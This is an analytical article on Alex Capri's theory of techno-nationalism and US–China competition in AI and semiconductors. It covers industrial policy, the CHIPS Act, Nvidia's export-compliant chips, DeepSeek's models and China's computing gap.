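# Alex Capri on US–China AI competition and AI as a strategic technology

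## Alex Capri and his theory of techno-nationalism

Alex Capri is a trade specialist at the National University of Singapore who writes about the technological rivalry between the United States and China. In his book *Techno-Nationalism: How It's Reshaping Trade, Geopolitics and Society* (Wiley, 2024), he argues that governments now treat certain technologies as instruments of national power, and that the world economy is reorganising around an American and a Chinese sphere as a result. Artificial intelligence is one of these technologies, and the two countries dominate it. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) puts their combined share in 2025 at more than 70 per cent of global AI investment and 80 per cent of breakthrough research.

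### Career and affiliations

Capri came to techno-nationalism through customs and supply chains. According to *Techno-Nationalism*, Fredrik Erixon's notes to a June 2025 podcast, he was a trade specialist at the US Treasury and the US Customs Service, then a consultant in Asia, and now teaches at the National University of Singapore's business school and its Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. From 2007 to 2012, he ran the accounting firm KPMG's Asia-Pacific trade and customs practice from Hong Kong, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Alex Capri*.

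His consulting work in China shaped the argument. He discussed that work in *Decoding the Techno-Economic Power Struggle, With Alex Capri*, a podcast recorded in April 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He recalled advising American, European and Japanese companies as they invested there in the early 2000s, when talk of China's "century of humiliation" and its return to greatness was already common in their boardrooms. He said it was apparent even then that things would end badly. This is partly hindsight, since his interviewer pointed out that he admits in the book that he did not at first see what China was doing.

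Several of Capri's affiliations bear on his views. His largest is with the Hinrich Foundation, a Singapore-based body that sponsors trade research, where he is a research fellow. According to *Techno-Nationalism* (2024), the foundation's announcement of the book launch, the book draws largely on research the foundation commissioned, including papers on data centres, undersea cables and the AI arms race. Capri is a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, and sits on the board of Purdue University's Krach Institute of Tech-Diplomacy, whose subject is one of the six elements of his framework. He also advises corporate boards on techno-nationalism, so he earns part of his living helping companies through the disruption he describes. He writes from inside the American and allied policy world and mostly addresses people who run supply chains, though these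 ties do not make him wrong.

### The definition and the six elements

Capri's definition of techno-nationalism has hardly changed in years. The Hinrich Foundation's *The weaponization of global value chains* (2021) summarises a 2021 webinar in which he described a return to a "mercantilist mindset", the old doctrine that a state should manage commerce to increase its own power. In *Alex Capri Interview*, a conversation with the US-ASEAN Business Council, Capri (2025) defined techno-nationalism as linking a country's technological prowess, through its major institutions, with its national security, economic strength and social stability. He includes social stability because social media now carry disinformation and what he calls narrative wars, so a rival's technology can unsettle a society from within.

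Capri divides techno-nationalism into six elements. The first is supply chain weaponization, in which governments use export controls, sanctions and investment screening to deny rivals strategic technology. Export controls forbid sending listed technology to certain buyers or require a licence to do so. In *Techno-Nationalism*, the transcript of Erixon's podcast for the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), Capri added that such measures now cover data flows and people with particular skills or nationalities, as well as goods.

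Capri told ITIF that strategic decoupling is a direct result of weaponization. He means the separation of supply chains for critical technologies while other trade continues, which is narrower than the diversifying of suppliers and removal of bottlenecks that firms have always done. A Chinese manufacturer that could lose its American chips next year has a reason to look for Chinese ones now, and the American supplier has a reason to look for other customers. When a supply chain splits, its factories have to relocate, which leads to the third element, reshoring, in which production moves home, closer to home or to trusted partners.

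In the same ITIF interview, however, Capri said that Beijing had practised "preemptive decoupling" for decades by protecting local industries and demanding technology from foreign investors. If so, separation began long before the recent American export controls, and those controls are as much a consequence of it as a cause.

The fourth element is innovation mercantilism, a phrase Capri credits to Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president. It means aggressive industrial policy in which the state funds and steers strategic technology, as the United States did for chip factories with the CHIPS and Science Act. The fifth, techno-diplomacy, is the pursuit of the same aims through other governments. In the third of a series of essays for Hinrich, Capri (2020) described its methods as enticements and concessions backed by the threat of negative outcomes. By April 2025 he thought American techno-diplomacy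 was breaking down because the second Trump administration had stopped working with historic allies on technology security.

The last element is a hybrid cold war, which is a background condition rather than a policy. Cyber theft, disinformation and the risk of cyber warfare are constant, while companies on both sides keep looking for business with each other.

### The feedback loop and the place of chips and AI

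Capri's six elements rest on the claim that technological strength comes from what he calls the technology feedback loop, in which government, defence bodies, universities and firms reinforce one another and each advance makes further ones easier. The state provides seed money where the risk is too high, or the return too distant, for private investors. His example in the US-ASEAN interview was the processing of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Rebuilding that industry in North America would take decades and would be unprofitable without public money. Firms then bring the expertise, and what they build serves both commercial and strategic purposes.

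Capri sees the pattern in the Cold War, when Washington gave companies such as Boeing and General Motors long-term projects that a pure free market would not have produced. He also sees it today in the government contracts of Microsoft, SpaceX and Amazon Web Services. He told ECIPE that the arrangement can distort markets and can make a company a target, because foreign governments come to treat it as a proxy for its home state.

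Capri lists 12 technologies that states compete over in this way, and calls them power multipliers. In the ITIF interview, he named semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, hypersonics (missiles and aircraft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), biotechnology, aerospace, and sensing and timing technologies. He also named advanced energy systems to ECIPE. Ray Powell and Carouso include advanced manufacturing in *Why Should We Care About Techno-Nationalism in the Indo-Pacific?*, their notes to a podcast with him.

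Of the 12, Capri puts semiconductors at the centre because all the others run on them. He sets AI beside them in what he calls the semiconductor-AI nexus, since advanced AI depends on advanced chips and on the data centres that house them. The chapter titles in *Techno-nationalism* show the same weighting, with five of the 29 mentioning chips or semiconductors and one mentioning AI.

Capri acknowledged to ECIPE in June 2025 that open-source software lets many more countries and companies use powerful AI. But the most advanced chips remain very hard to make, and the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control their production. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can therefore do more by withholding chips than by trying to contain software.

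Capri has since shifted his emphasis to AI, which he placed "at centre stage" in February 2026. He called it the foundation of virtually all industries, including advanced chip production. AI and chips now depend on each other in the nexus.

### Three layers of trade

If the contest concerns 12 technologies, most trade should be able to continue. Capri explained how to ITIF by dividing the global economy into three layers. The top layer is strategic goods, where he expects American and Chinese supply chains to keep separating. The bottom layer is ordinary goods such as food, drink and cheap consumer electronics, where nobody much minds who makes or buys them. The middle layer is grey-zone trade, which covers thousands of dual-use products (those with both civilian and military uses) that companies sell legally and in high volume but that a government could restrict overnight.

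Among products that an exporter might ship to China, a chip for training large AI models belongs in the top layer because it is part of the semiconductor-AI nexus. A kettle belongs in the bottom layer, and a mass-produced infrared sensor that works equally well in a car or a military drone belongs in the grey zone.

Two things could move the sensor up. First, the US could add a buyer to its entity list, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. A listing applies to the buyer, so the same sensor could be blocked for one Chinese company and remain legal for another. Second, after an outside shock, a government might restrict the whole class of product, and the exporter would lose every Chinese customer at once. Capri's examples of such shocks were a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, an incident in the South China Sea, and an escalation of the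 war in Ukraine that implicated China.

Computing power has recently undergone this shift. In *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, November 2026), the historian Chris Miller reported that Washington had restricted China's access to overseas data centres.

The boundaries between the layers are not fixed, and goods can move down as well as up. In January 2026, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, the US government replaced its presumption of denial for advanced chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Broad tariffs can also disrupt trade in ordinary goods such as kettles, because they apply regardless of layer. When Capri gave the interview, US tariffs on Chinese goods had passed 100 per cent, and he conceded that trade in almost anything would decouple rapidly if they stayed there. In 2026 he applied the term "dual-use" to all the AI that Silicon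 Valley is releasing, yet AI is also on his list of strategic technologies. Military usefulness alone therefore cannot separate the top layer from the middle one, and in practice the line falls where governments have drawn it so far.

### What is old and what is new

Capri thinks techno-nationalism began long before the competition with China. He told ECIPE that the Dutch East India Company, a trading corporation of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, was one of the earliest techno-nationalist structures and helped to open the economic and technological divide between the West and the rest. He calls the First World War the war of chemists and engineers, and he continues the history through the Second World War, the nuclear arms race, the space race and the Cold War. The Asian Century Institute's *Techno-nationalism* (2025), a sympathetic article on the book, gives the American example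 of Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, who made it a priority to obtain British technology, by theft if necessary.

Capri argues that the US–China rivalry is new in that the two countries depend on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely separate economies, so denying technology to Moscow cost American firms little. American and Chinese firms spent three decades building joint supply chains, and partnerships between companies and governments now cross borders far more than they used to. Yet self-sufficiency in the 12 technologies has never been more valuable. Capri calls this a paradox. It explains why companies are so prominent in his framework, since each new restriction on China also affects a Western firm with Chinese customers or suppliers.

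### Competitive coexistence

The paradox raises the question of whether the two powers can reach "competitive coexistence", which Capri leaves open in the book. By this he means that they would keep trading in large, perhaps growing, volumes while their strategic industries split apart. He told ITIF in April 2025 that nobody knows. He said it might be messy and full of friction, but the stacked economy could keep going for a long time.

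Atkinson, who was interviewing Capri, took a harsher view. He called the contest a mixed martial arts "battle to the death" and saw a partial division of markets as the only way out. For instance, the West would protect Boeing and Airbus at home, and China would keep its own market for its own aircraft maker. The two men differ less than their language suggests, since both expect strategic industries to divide. Whether that division leads to a stable arrangement depends on what China wants. If it wants self-sufficiency, the arrangement can be stable once each side has its own supply chains, but if it wants dominance, the two sides will keep competing for every other country's market. Capri thinks China's leaders have openly said they want self-sufficiency, but he declined to say which of the two China wants.

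Capri has since become more pessimistic. In June 2025 he told ECIPE that the world faced a reorganisation into two blocs, not full deglobalisation. By February 2026 he was writing of a rivalry that "ruptures the international system", and he described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear that the other will. Recent events fit his later view better. The Straits Times reported that a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 ended without extending the Busan truce, the trade agreement that had steadied relations since October 2025 and that expires in January.

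### How much the framework explains

The framework works well for sorting events. The Asian Century Institute easily places American chip controls and Chinese limits on critical minerals under weaponization, and the search for trusted suppliers under reshoring. To explain causes, however, the institute has to look outside the six elements. It points to the offshoring of Western manufacturing between 1990 and 2010, which allowed China to absorb foreign technology, and to the financial crisis of 2008, which Chinese leaders read as a sign of American weakness. This history is quite persuasive, but one could accept either it or the framework without the other.

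Atkinson praised the book to Capri as "almost like an encyclopedia", from which a reader could take five chapters and leave the rest. Chapters that can be read separately are a virtue in a reference work, but they are more awkward in a theory, because its parts ought to depend on one another.

The framework's main weakness is that it does not explain how governments choose among measures. Its six elements list what a government can do to a rival or for itself, but not which measures it will pick or when it will drop one. Capri told ITIF that he was not prepared for the Trump administration's abandonment of allies, although techno-diplomacy is one of his headings. A single label can also obscure how differently the two countries operate. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) attributes American progress in AI largely to private investment and Chinese progress to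 state planning. Capri's narrower claims, such as that control of chips confers power over AI or that trade in strategic goods will keep dividing, are stronger and easier to disprove. The American decision of January 2026 to consider selling China advanced chips is already hard to reconcile with the second claim.

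## State funding for AI and chips in China and the United States

Capri thinks China has practised innovation mercantilism for decades and that the United States adopted it late, largely in response. Capri wrote in *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* (2021) that both countries now want to make chips at home and are spending heavily to do so.

### China's long industrial policy

Capri's fullest account of China's chip policy is *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War* (2020). It starts in the 1960s with a factory in Wuxi that trained the country's first generation of chip engineers. The sixth five-year plan (1981–85) created a group to modernise the industry, and planners soon turned to foreign partners. Under Project 908, Chinese companies formed joint ventures with firms such as Philips, Nortel and NEC. Under Project 909, during the ninth plan (1996–2000), NEC's engineers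 trained local staff for China's first production of DRAM, the working memory in computers.

Beijing used access to its market as leverage over foreign companies. To sell in China, they might have to take a local partner, hand over designs or do some of their research there. In a 2017 survey by the US Commerce Department, 25 American companies with more than $25 billion in annual chip sales reported that China had required them to form joint ventures or transfer technology. Beijing announced in October 2019 that it would abolish forced transfer, though Capri noted that provinces and cities had never applied such policies uniformly.

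Capri explains what happened to the technology afterwards using a sequence from the US Trade Representative's 2018 investigation of China: introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate. His clearest example is high-speed rail. In the early 2000s, Alstom and Siemens agreed to give valuable designs to their Chinese partners. Those partners later merged into CRRC, which is now the world's largest train maker and bids against both companies for contracts abroad. Capri had this behaviour in mind when he told ITIF that China had begun decoupling long before Washington did.

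China's state spending grew much larger after 2014, when Beijing published a national chip plan that called for $150 billion from central and local government. By 2019 the central fund had about $29 billion, and the US chip industry's trade association estimated that provinces and cities had raised another $80 billion. Made in China 2025, a wider programme for ten industries including AI, may have involved $300 billion over a decade. The targets were hardly realistic. McKinsey calculated that China could meet its goal for contract chipmaking only if virtually all the world's growth in capacity took place there.

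In 2020 Capri did not think state funding had made China self-sufficient in chips. He wrote that state-built champions generally have a dubious record, because officials misallocate funds, insiders seek favours and nobody punishes poor performance. Yangtze Memory, a state-backed maker of storage chips, kept receiving cash despite mounting losses, and he warned that such firms could flood the market. Its parent, Tsinghua Unigroup, defaulted on a bond that November and went through a court-led restructuring, but Yangtze Memory survived and became a serious competitor in flash memory. The policy wasted a great deal of money, but judging it by its losses alone would have understated its strategic value.

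Capri was less careful with Huawei, the telecoms company, when he took Washington's campaign against it as evidence that Chinese industrial policy works. The campaign shows that American officials feared Huawei, but not how much of its success came from the state. Capri himself wrote that the company's rise was not due exclusively to Beijing's strategies.

### From state plans to AI

According to Capri, the state builds AI capability mostly by supplying what AI developers need. It pays for chip plants and laboratories and trains large numbers of engineers, and what they learn spreads between universities, the military and firms through the technology feedback loop. Capri particularly emphasizes the number of skilled people. When Washington restricted Huawei in 2019, the company had 10,000 engineers work around the clock in three shifts, rewriting code and redesigning products to limit the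 damage. Capri concluded that whoever could develop and use the smartest people at scale would probably win.

In a 2017 plan, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with a target of 70 per cent use of new AI devices and agents by 2027. The third round of China's chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, close to what Congress gave the American chip industry.

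The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, supports part of Capri's account. Its *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) says that state-backed facilities help synthetic biology move quickly from research to production. It attributes the advantage in robotics and autonomous systems to a dense manufacturing base, where progress in one technology helps related ones. These fields depend heavily on physical plant, which a state can build or subsidise.

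China's best language models are harder to credit to the state. DeepSeek grew out of a privately owned hedge fund, and Alibaba developed its Qwen models as a commercial business. The state helped both through Chinese universities and infrastructure, but no ministry chose DeepSeek as a champion, as planners did with the chipmakers. In Capri's railway example, engineers could study a finished foreign train, whereas AI developers' goals change every few months, too often for a five-year plan to guide them well. Brookings' contrast between American private investment and Chinese state planning is therefore too simple for this part of the industry.

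The Hinrich Foundation's summary of Capri's *AI arms race shakes tech, trade, and truth* (2023) says the United States had some 4,600 newly funded AI companies "from 2003 to 2022", about 3.5 times China's total. The start year appears to be a mistake. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 has 4,643 American and 1,337 Chinese companies, which gives the same ratio, but its count begins in 2013. If so, the American figure is more impressive, because it covers ten years rather than twenty. The count is still a weak guide to the contest because it gives a tiny start-up the same weight as a leading laboratory and ends before 2023, when a hedge fund set up DeepSeek with its own money. Capri did not rely heavily on the figure, and the same summary warns that the American lead is smaller than such numbers suggest, partly because China can expand its own pool of talent.

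### Capri's case for American industrial policy

In January 2020, Capri asked whether a country in a technology race should slow its opponent or speed itself up. Executives he interviewed in Silicon Valley preferred the second option and wanted public money for research and education, as long as it came without conditions that would cut them off from global supply chains. US government funding for university research had fallen to 28th among 39 countries as a share of GDP.

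That August, Capri (2020) developed the argument in *Techno-nationalism and the US-China tech innovation race*. He held that governments are uniquely able to promote "blue-sky" technologies because private investors avoid such risks and delays, the same reason he later gave for rare earths. He wanted Washington to use public money to strengthen markets, universities and defence research, while multinational companies remained the main source of innovation. He did not want it to copy China's centralised system. He also described a case in which state activism hurt the American chip firms it was supposed to protect.

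Capri cites the precedent of SEMATECH, a research consortium that the US government and 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, when Japan led the industry. The members shared research costs and worked together on manufacturing methods. By the 1990s American firms had regained the lead, and Capri gives the consortium much of the credit.

That probably gives SEMATECH too much credit. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the US government also took major trade measures against Japan in the same period. Japan's financial crash and the rise of South Korean memory makers helped the Americans too. With so many causes at work, the recovery that coincided with SEMATECH cannot show how large a recovery public money buys. SEMATECH also had an easier task, because its members already ran chip plants in the United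 States and needed to run them better, whereas by 2021 the country had only 12 per cent of world chipmaking capacity, down from 37 per cent in 1990.

According to *Rewire* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the US government has played a major role in the chip industry since the first integrated circuit, including by funding scientific research.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

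Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act* calls it a $280 billion law, but less than a fifth of that was direct funding for chips. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the chip fund, which the Carnegie Endowment (2022) divides into $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, $11 billion for research and development, and $2.7 billion for other purposes.

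Most of the remainder is authorisations for science agencies, which permit spending but leave later budgets to provide the money. Those budgets have fallen well short. For 2024, the Act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, and Congress provided about $9 billion. The Trump administration then proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half for 2026. Capri's executives had asked first for research and education, the part of the Act that Washington has funded least reliably.

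A chipmaker seeking a factory grant applies to the Commerce Department, which negotiates preliminary terms, examines the project and signs a contract. The department then pays in instalments as the company meets construction and production milestones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, agreed preliminary terms for its Arizona site in April 2024 and signed a contract that November. Its $6.6 billion grant covers about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend there. A separate tax credit is often worth more than the grant. It began at 25 per cent of the cost of a plant and its equipment, and Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. Todd Achilles of the University of California, Berkeley, a critic of TSMC's award quoted in Semiconductor Digest, estimated the likely cost to taxpayers at over $20 billion, including loan guarantees and tax credits.

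Dan Kim, who worked on the programme, recalled in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that officials had to choose among some 500 potential applications. They gave priority to two clusters of factories for leading-edge logic chips, the class that includes AI processors. They also prioritised memory and older "foundational" chips, but not conventional packaging, in which a finished chip receives its casing and connections.

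A company that takes a grant must also agree not to materially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, with looser limits on older chips. In the Hinrich Foundation's *CHIPS on the table* (2022), Capri predicted that recipients would find it harder to resist Washington's China policy and might face reprisals from Beijing. He called the Act a turn to "managed trade", which the Act's supporters saw as a necessary evil. They considered chips a public good because power grids and food supplies depend on them. Capri accepted the strategic case but warned that forced reshoring might fail or yield products fit only for a protected home market. He calls the second outcome the Galapagos syndrome and gives the example of NEC, which dominated Japan's mobile phone market for decades with local standards and left the business in 2013.

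### Results so far

Capri's book has a chapter on bringing chip manufacturing back to America. In the 2021 paper, which also covered this question, he estimated that $50 billion over five years would raise the American share of world capacity only from 12 to about 15 per cent. Building and running a plant cost at least 30 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, doubted that the country had enough skilled workers.

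TSMC's Arizona project has borne out some of that caution. Bue (2026) reports in *Chips in the Desert* that by August 2024 state officials were dealing with the project's third delay since construction began in 2021, while TSMC had finished a plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in two years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Arizona project was far larger and more complex. The first Arizona plant began volume production at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer of Blackwell processors for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so the plant reduces American dependence on Taiwan but does not end it.

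The Act was not the only reason for the plant. TSMC announced the $12 billion project in May 2020, after months of diplomatic pressure and two years before the grants existed. *Semiconductor tariffs as policy whiplash* records that in March 2025, with the Trump administration threatening tariffs on imported chips, the company raised its commitment by $100 billion to $165 billion. Trump used the occasion to question whether the Act was useful at all. Mike Schmidt, who had run the grant programme, replied that it had been a critical catalyst and that tariffs alone would not revive the industry. The dates suggest that pressure started the project and the subsidy made a much larger version affordable, though nobody can say what TSMC would have built without the grant.

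Washington has also changed the terms of its funding. In August 2025 the government took a stake of just under 10 per cent in Intel, the largest American chipmaker, and paid the $8.9 billion price with funds it had already awarded to the company. It took no seat on the board, so the arrangement falls some way short of Chinese state ownership, but it goes further than the partnerships Capri described in 2020. The same month, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from the non-profit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the research body closest in purpose to SEMATECH.

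### The economic objections

The economist Anne Krueger (2022) agreed that countries should diversify their sources of chips, but doubted that large subsidies and government management would keep American firms in the lead. She also opposed using the CHIPS Act as a model for other industries. Taiwan's vulnerability is a main reason for the Act, but a group of Taiwanese signatories expected it to do lasting damage to TSMC and Taiwan's economy without creating a sustainable American chip cluster. In *How America's CHIPS Act hurts Taiwan*, published in The Jordan Times, they wrote that Japan would be a better place for new plants.

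Capri told ECIPE in June 2025 that the old criticisms of industrial policy, that it distorts markets and never works, needed rethinking in a period of geopolitical volatility. He argued that a free market would place each stage of production where it was most efficient but would not account for the cost of losing access in a crisis. Governments would have to subsidise new supply chains for five to ten years, and some of the ventures would fail, in a process he called "techno-nationalist creative destruction".

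This is a good argument for paying something for security, but it does not show how much to pay or whether a particular factory is worth its subsidy, and Krueger's doubts are about those questions. Capri's phrase also borrows from a theory in which failing firms close and release their workers and capital to better ones. A government will find it very hard to let a chipmaker close if it regards the company as vital to national security, and harder still if it owns a tenth of it. In 2020 Capri complained that nobody punished state-built champions for performing badly. He has not said how Washington would avoid the same problem with Intel.

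## Nvidia, DeepSeek and US export controls on AI chips

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed two chips that fell just below the limit and sold those instead. In his August 2023 paper on the AI arms race, Capri drew two dilemmas from this episode. Western governments want to restrict China's access to advanced AI without doing too much damage to their own companies. They also want to reduce the risks in AI supply chains without decoupling completely.

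### How Nvidia got below the limit

The rule that Washington published on 7 October 2022 covered only chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions and needed a licence.

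The speed of the links matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange results. According to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen, a specialist in AI policy, US officials assumed Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that met one condition but not the other. But Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. It builds in redundancy to work around manufacturing defects, and it made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links without reducing their processing power. Nvidia made the H800 from its newer and much faster H100 on the same principle.

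| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

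Commerce closed the gap a year later with a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the condition on link speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their processing power alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions began for a chip of its size.

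In his paper, Capri expected China to narrow the American lead by using slightly older chips, buying on a growing black market, training more of its own talent, and breaking up the coalition that Washington needs to enforce its controls. He did not expect the controls to be fully effective, since technology companies had often found ways around earlier ones to keep doing business with China.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

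In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July. The Washington Examiner reported that in August Trump agreed to speed up the licences in return for 15 per cent of Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. That morning, federal prosecutors in Texas had announced that they had intercepted $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change to case-by-case review in January, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200's performance score is more than three times the limit that had blocked exports of the A100 in 2022.

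The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions attached to the new licences. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and that total shipments will stay below half of those to equivalent American users. Licensees must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. This is an attempt to reduce risk without full decoupling, Capri's second aim, but it depends on American officials knowing what happens inside Chinese data centres.

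Few H200s seem to have reached China under this policy. Reality Is Malleable's *The Chip Door China May Not Walk Through*, a personal essay, cites a Reuters report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy H200s, but none had been delivered. Chinese buyers hesitated, apparently because Beijing wanted investment to stay with domestic chipmakers. If so, Capri's expectation that trade in strategic goods would keep dividing still held after the American reversal, because China maintained the separation.

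The first dilemma also looks easier than it did in 2023. The think tank IFP estimated in 2026 that factories had made about 250,000 H200s for China, using capacity that would otherwise almost certainly have gone to American customers. Nvidia reportedly moved some H200 production to newer chips because American demand was strong. While the factories are full, Nvidia can sell to other customers what it cannot sell to China, so the controls cost it much less. That would change if the boom in AI spending ended.

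### Extending the controls to AI models

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to AI models themselves. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, defended the measure as a brief curb on foreign access meant to keep infrastructure safe.

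Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, already covered the weights of closed models. These weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which the developer of a closed model keeps private. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026. Model developers therefore have no published figure comparable to those chip designers can use to calculate whether a product needs a licence.

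In Capri's terms this is supply chain weaponization. A government can cut off all of a closed model's customers in a day because they reach it through the developer's servers, whereas chips already sold keep working after an export ban. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. Since the leading American models are closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open, Washington has more power to withhold American AI than to stop other countries from using China's.

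### Capri's reading of DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a hard American mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1, which had come out in full only the month before. Some people concluded that a country could build advanced AI without the best chips.

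Capri expressed doubts about DeepSeek in a February 2025 interview with the US-ASEAN Business Council. He said it had relied on distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another, and had used ChatGPT data that was "open source". He added that DeepSeek had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia chips for its initial set-up and that many people thought it depended on Nvidia more than it admitted.

His claim about distillation is partly right. ChatGPT's outputs were not open source, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using them to build competing models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek's papers describe distillation only from its own models, such as using R1's answers to train smaller ones. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged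 that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models. This accusation strengthens the general charge but doesn't show how DeepSeek built R1 a year earlier.

The distillation explanation also omits much of what DeepSeek did. Its V3 model, on which R1 is based, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or word fragment, which greatly reduces the computation. To turn V3 into a reasoning model, engineers had it attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarded answers that a computer verified as correct. Other laboratories copied these methods because they worked and DeepSeek had published them.

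Capri's figure of 10,000 chips is sound. In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek described Fire-Flyer, a computing cluster with 10,000 A100s that its parent hedge fund had built before the controls began. But according to its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, not those A100s. Nvidia had slowed down the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each to reach its famous cost of $5.6 million. That total excludes earlier research and experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

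The report also describes how engineers coped with the H800's slow links by sending each piece of text to no more than four groups of chips and setting aside part of every processor to manage communication. So the controls stimulated some innovation, but DeepSeek was working on American chips that Washington had left legal by mistake. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

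### A lead in chips and a lead in models

Capri estimated in the same interview that the United States and a few friendly countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, probably had a lead of 10 to 15 years in the supply chains for the most advanced chips. He said the lead would last until someone else learned to make the machinery, tools and chemicals, or found another way to produce such chips in volume. That June he told ECIPE that China was years, possibly decades, from mastering them.

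The size of the lead depends on the measure. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, five years before a Chinese-made chip of that class appeared in a Huawei phone. The gap in machinery is longer. Manufacturers make the most advanced chips in volume using extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints tiny circuits with light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. ASML built a prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines appeared in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had completed a prototype early that year but had not yet made working chips with it. The government's target for working chips was 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

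Capri's range implies that China would catch up between 2035 and 2040. That is later than the people working on the project expect, but earlier than if China took as long as ASML did. China's task is easier than ASML's was, because its engineers know that the method works and some of them used to work for ASML. The forecast is still reasonable for the whole supply chain, but it overstates the gap between finished chips.

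Huawei's chips in 2026 remained well behind Nvidia's. By its own specifications, Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* takes this lag as evidence that the export controls are working. The controls clearly contribute to the lag, since they deny Huawei access to TSMC's factories and ASML's best machines, but China would probably trail somewhat without them.

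China has much less computing capacity as a result. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing at about five to one in 2025. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap, because a country can spread its chips over many data centres, but no Chinese company could match Colossus 2 for a single very large training run.

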